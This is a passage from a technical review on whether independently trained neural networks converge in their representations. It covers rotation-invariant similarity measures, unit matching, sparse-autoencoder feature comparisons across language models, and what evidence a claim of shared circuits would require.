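Its assumptions are far from ordinary training. The learners choose the best possible matrix of inner products directly, without a network. They needed billions of examples to agree on the order of distances among a few inputs. Each learner may receive the inputs in its own form, such as images or text, but different inputs must never look the same to it. Captions that fit many images break that condition.

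Shi and colleagues tested the prediction in real networks by training image models on 500,000 CIFAR-5m pictures with the two losses. The prediction failed, and even the neighbour sets differed in all 64 pairs of runs. Fitting a curve removed a median of 15 per cent of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit, compared with 100 per cent in a control built to follow the theorem exactly.

### The competing claims

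| Study | Claim | Property tested | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Capable models converge on one model of reality, down to the distances between inputs | The ten nearest of about 1,000 inputs | Overlap in the nearest one per cent rose with capability among older models; the trend mostly fails to predict newer ones |
| Gröger and colleagues | Models converge on local neighbourhoods, with little evidence of global convergence | Neighbour overlap and measures such as CKA, calibrated after a search over layers | Chance did not create the neighbour trend; calibrated RSA also had a trend among older models, so global convergence remains open |
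| Koepke and colleagues | Vision and language models share coarse structure without fine-grained agreement | Neighbour overlap in up to 15 million inputs; RSA and CKA on ImageNet | The models share a broad layout but disagree about close neighbours far more than two models of the same kind do |
| *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* | Links between inputs converge both locally and globally, and exact distances much less | Neighbour and spanning-tree links, with and without agreement in length | Models share some links beyond nearest neighbours, but no one has shown that these increase with size; the size trend weakens when lengths must match |
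| Shi and colleagues | The studies conflict because their tests differ in scale, strictness and calibration | The other studies' scores on shared models, and theorems about simple learners | Scale and overlapping definitions explain much of the conflict; Theorem 3 holds in its own setting and failed in trained networks |

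## Do similar representations imply shared features or circuits?

The evidence for convergence so far concerns how networks arrange their inputs. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network by its parts, often want to test the stronger claim that different networks contain the same features (internal signals for particular concepts) and the same circuits (connected features that together carry out a computation). CKA and Procrustes can't establish this claim on their own, because rotating a representation changes what its units respond to but doesn't change the scores.

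### A representation rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose a network with two units processes four photographs. Unit 1 is positive if the photograph contains an animal, and unit 2 is positive if it shows an outdoor scene. A second network has the same representation, rotated by 45 degrees.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Rotated unit 1 | Rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, outdoors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
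| Animal, indoors | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| No animal, outdoors | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| No animal, indoors | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The rotation preserves every distance between photographs, so linear CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. Yet the second network has no animal unit. One of its units is positive only for animals indoors, and the other only for animals outdoors. The original animal unit has a correlation of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ with each of them, and the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing of units is also 0.71.

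The second network still encodes the concept, because the sum of its two units is proportional to the animal signal. A linear classifier can therefore find animals along a diagonal direction, but CKA and Procrustes treat this direction like any other. A perfect score guarantees that a linear classifier can read the same information from both networks, but it doesn't show that either network has a unit for animals or that later layers use the animal direction.

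The contrast can be much greater in larger layers. If 512 uncorrelated units have equal variance, a random rotation leaves each unit with a best-match correlation of only about 0.13, while CKA stays at 1.

### One-to-one and soft matching

Let $r_{ij}$ be the correlation between unit $i$ of one network and unit $j$ of another. If both networks have $N$ units, one-to-one matching looks for the pairing $\Pi$ with the highest average correlation:

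$$s_{\text{one-to-one}}=\max_{\Pi}\ \frac1N\sum_i r_{i,\Pi(i)} .$$

This doesn't work for networks of different widths. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, therefore let a unit divide its weight among several partners:

$$s_{\text{soft}}=\max_{P\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,r_{ij},\qquad \sum_jP_{ij}=\frac1{N_X},\quad \sum_iP_{ij}=\frac1{N_Y}.$$

$P_{ij}$ is the weight that links unit $i$ to unit $j$. The constraints give every unit in a network the same total weight. When the widths are equal, the score is the same as for one-to-one matching.

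Soft matching's constraints prevent a wide network from scoring as similar to everything. Suppose that networks X and Y have three units each, that none of X's units correlates with any of Y's, and that a third network contains copies of all six. Semi-matching, which gives each unit its best partner without any constraint, scores X and Y as perfectly similar to the third network, even though their similarity to each other is zero. Soft matching gives X and Y a score of 0.5 each with the third network, because each has counterparts for only half of that network's units.

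### Do networks align unit by unit?

*Convergent Learning* (2015), an early study, found that separately trained networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the directions that span them, though some individual features did recur reliably. As a control, researchers have since rotated one network's representation at random and recomputed the matching score. If the original units match better than the rotated ones, the networks share something that rotation-invariant measures ignore.

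When Khosla and Williams rotated one network's representation, its soft matching score with the other network fell gradually as the rotation increased, in both early and late convolutional layers. The same happened for networks with different random seeds, architectures and training datasets. The networks' units were therefore more alike than they needed to be for the networks to arrange inputs in the same way.

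*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) repeated the test on larger convolutional networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. The table gives the range of one-to-one scores across each network's layers.

| Network | Original units | After rotation | Lead of original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 | 10–202% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 | 3–181% |
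| VGG-16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 | 22–81% |
| VGG-19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 | 42–90% |

The last column presumably gives the original units' lead as a percentage of the rotated score. Kapoor and colleagues call it a drop, but some of the figures exceed 100 per cent, and a drop can't. The original units match better in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. Rotated units can score as high as 0.74, so a high matching score is weak evidence of shared units without the rotation control.

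In vision transformers, however, Kapoor and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between original and rotated scores at any layer. Khosla and Williams suggest that nonlinearities such as ReLU favour particular axes because they act on each unit separately. This could explain why transformers differ, since each block adds its output to a running sum and no such nonlinearity acts directly on that sum.

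The theorem on adjacent layers in *Contravariance Theory* formalizes this argument about nonlinearities. A second result is that if two minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task agree up to a linear map at the last layer, they must also agree at earlier layers, and their units should match there too. Real networks usually have more units than the task requires, so they may not be minimal.

Kapoor and colleagues question whether networks converge because of the task. In their vision models, most of the alignment appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), long before accuracy peaked. They attribute this alignment mainly to the networks' shared inputs and architecture. But they measured its timing with Procrustes, so their result doesn't show when individual units come to match.

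Matching units can also change how networks rank against brains. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with human brain scans. Linear predictivity barely distinguished them, but soft matching ranked convolutional networks above transformers in similarity to the ventral stream, a set of visual areas involved in recognising objects. Soft matching had also separated these two architectures best in Bo and colleagues' comparison of vision models.

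### Units that mix several features

A low matching score doesn't prove that two networks have different features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. Two networks may then have the same features but combine them differently in individual units.

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate how much this lowers the score. If one network gives each feature its own unit and the other mixes $n$ uncorrelated features equally in each unit, the best match has a correlation of $1/\sqrt n$. This is 0.71 for two features, as in the rotated example, and 0.58 for three.

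Researchers try to undo the mixing with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a much longer list $h$ in which nearly all entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from that list. In a common version,

$$h=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Wa+b)\big),\qquad \hat a=Dh+c .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat a$ close to $a$. Each entry $h_j$ is the activation of one latent, and column $d_j$ of the decoder is the direction this latent adds to the reconstruction. Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

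An SAE latent is not necessarily a feature of the original network. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use "feature" only for a property of the network, which latents may or may not capture. One feature can split across several latents, or a latent for a specific concept can take over part of what a more general latent represents.

Longon and colleagues first used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on small networks that compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks with different seeds mixed their shared features differently across units. Comparing SAE latents instead of units raised soft-matching scores sharply for networks with 16 and 32 units, but lowered them for networks with 8 units, where the two seeds had few features in common.

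Longon and colleagues then compared image classifiers trained from different seeds. Using SAE latents instead of units raised soft-matching scores in a deep layer of ResNet-50 and in both layers tested in a vision transformer, but lowered them in an intermediate ResNet layer. With ridge regression, predicting one network's latents from the other's worked worse than predicting units from units in all the image classifiers. They attribute this to accumulated reconstruction errors. Whether SAEs reveal hidden similarity therefore depends on the measure, and in real networks there are no known features to check the latents against.

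### Comparing features across language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether different language models arrange their features in similar ways. Latents have no natural order, so they had to be paired first:

1. Run the same text through both models and record every latent's activations.
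2. Pair each latent in one SAE with the most strongly correlated latent in the other.
3. Remove pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no keyword in common among their five most activating tokens.
4. Remove pairs in which several latents share one partner.

This usually left 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs. Lan and colleagues then compared the decoder directions of the paired latents, so each row of the matrix stood for a latent instead of an input. The baseline paired latents at random.

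| Models compared | SVCCA | Random pairs | RSA | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, middle layers | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 | 0.0004 |
| Gemma-1-2B before and after instruction training | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |

SVCCA and RSA scores are both far above their baselines and highest between middle layers. But the conclusion that the feature spaces are *highly* similar depends on SVCCA. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the RSA scores suggest a weaker similarity.

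The gap may arise because SVCCA and RSA have different invariances. If a linear map $M$ turns one model's activations into the other's, and two paired latents always have the same activation, then their decoder directions should be related by $d'=Md$. If $M$ stretched some directions far more than others, CCA between the two sets of directions would still be 1, but RSA would usually fall. A high SVCCA score could therefore reflect a linear relation between the models' activations rather than a shared geometry of features. RSA may also be low because directions in a high-dimensional space are often nearly perpendicular. The distances between them are then almost equal, so small errors can change their order.

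The random baseline shows that correct pairing matters, but it doesn't account for the effect of filtering. The scores describe only the selected pairs of latents. In a comparison of two SAEs trained on the same small model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94.

Two controls help to separate the effects of the language model from those of the SAE. When Lan and colleagues compared a trained model with a copy that had random weights, only about 1 per cent of pairs survived filtering and similarity was very low, so the similarity between trained models reflects something they learned. But two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same layers of one model had an average SVCCA of only 0.376, so differences between latents can't yet be taken as differences between models. Better training might raise the figure, because these SAEs were trained on about 1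 per cent as much data as some of the public ones.

### Shared dictionaries

Later researchers have tested whether latents are stable and whether several models can share one set. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) trained SAEs of different sizes on text embeddings from two models. When latents were matched by activation similarity, 59.7 per cent of those for one model and 66.4 per cent for the other had a match in every larger SAE. More common features were more likely to persist. A match between two models may therefore depend partly on how many latents the researcher chose.

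*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains one dictionary on four language models of about a billion parameters each, so latents don't have to be paired after training. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. The models come from different families and split text into tokens differently, so the method first aligns stretches of the same text. The dictionary retains 96.6 per cent of the variance that separate SAEs explain, and its latents correlate across models 1.8 times as strongly as latents matched after separate training.

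That comparison favours the shared dictionary, because its training rewards latents that let one model's activations reconstruct another's. Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and added new models, which matched it about as well as the original four did, so the dictionary isn't limited to the models it started with. But the new encoders also learned from the latents that the original models had selected, so the agreement still isn't independent of training.

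*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead maps four models into a common space before training a single SAE. For matched inputs, the sets of 32 active latents in two models had a Jaccard similarity of 0.59 to 0.61, or about 24 shared latents. The overlap was just as high for a model left out of the SAE's training. Here too, the models reach the SAE only after adapters have mapped them into the common space.

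These studies show that one set of latents can describe several models well. They don't establish that each model would yield the same latents on its own, or that the models use them in the same way.

### What a claim about circuits needs

Even a perfect match between units doesn't imply a shared mechanism. Suppose two networks both have the original animal and outdoor units, but one network's output depends only on the animal unit and the other's only on the outdoor unit. CKA and soft matching are both 1, but setting the animal unit to zero removes the first network's output and leaves the second's unchanged.

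Suvorikova and colleagues make a similar distinction for latents from two SAEs trained on the same layer. They compare latents by decoder direction, by activation and by causal effect, which is the change in the model's output when one removes a latent. Decoder directions can be identical while the activations never overlap, and the reverse is also possible. If the rest of the model is a linear map $J$, the causal similarity of latents $j$ and $k$ is

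$$s_{\text{causal}}=\rho_{jk}\cdot\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k),$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is their activation similarity. Two latents that are always active together can therefore have unrelated or even opposite effects on the output. Latents that are rarely active together can't have a high causal similarity in this linear case.

Testing whether matched features have the same function requires intervening on them. A researcher can remove or strengthen the matched feature in each network and compare how the outputs change, using mismatched features as a control. When Ognev and colleagues strengthened one of their shared latents, every model shifted towards the same concept, and the latent's effects on the models' vocabularies overlapped far more than those of mismatched latents.

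The agreement was only partial, however. Scores for how clearly a description fits a latent's activations correlated above 0.9 between models, but scores for whether the latent has the described effect on the output correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. A second test of output effects gave a correlation of 0.48. Latents that detected particular tokens had no steering effect. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that a shared latent has the same causal effect in every model.

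A shared circuit also requires matching connections. Changing an earlier feature should change the same later feature in both networks, and blocking that connection should have the same effect on their behaviour. The matched parts must also be shown to account for most of the behaviour, since each network may have other ways of reaching the same answer. The steering tests on shared latents changed one latent at a time and compared outputs, so they support partly shared features but did not test the connections between them.
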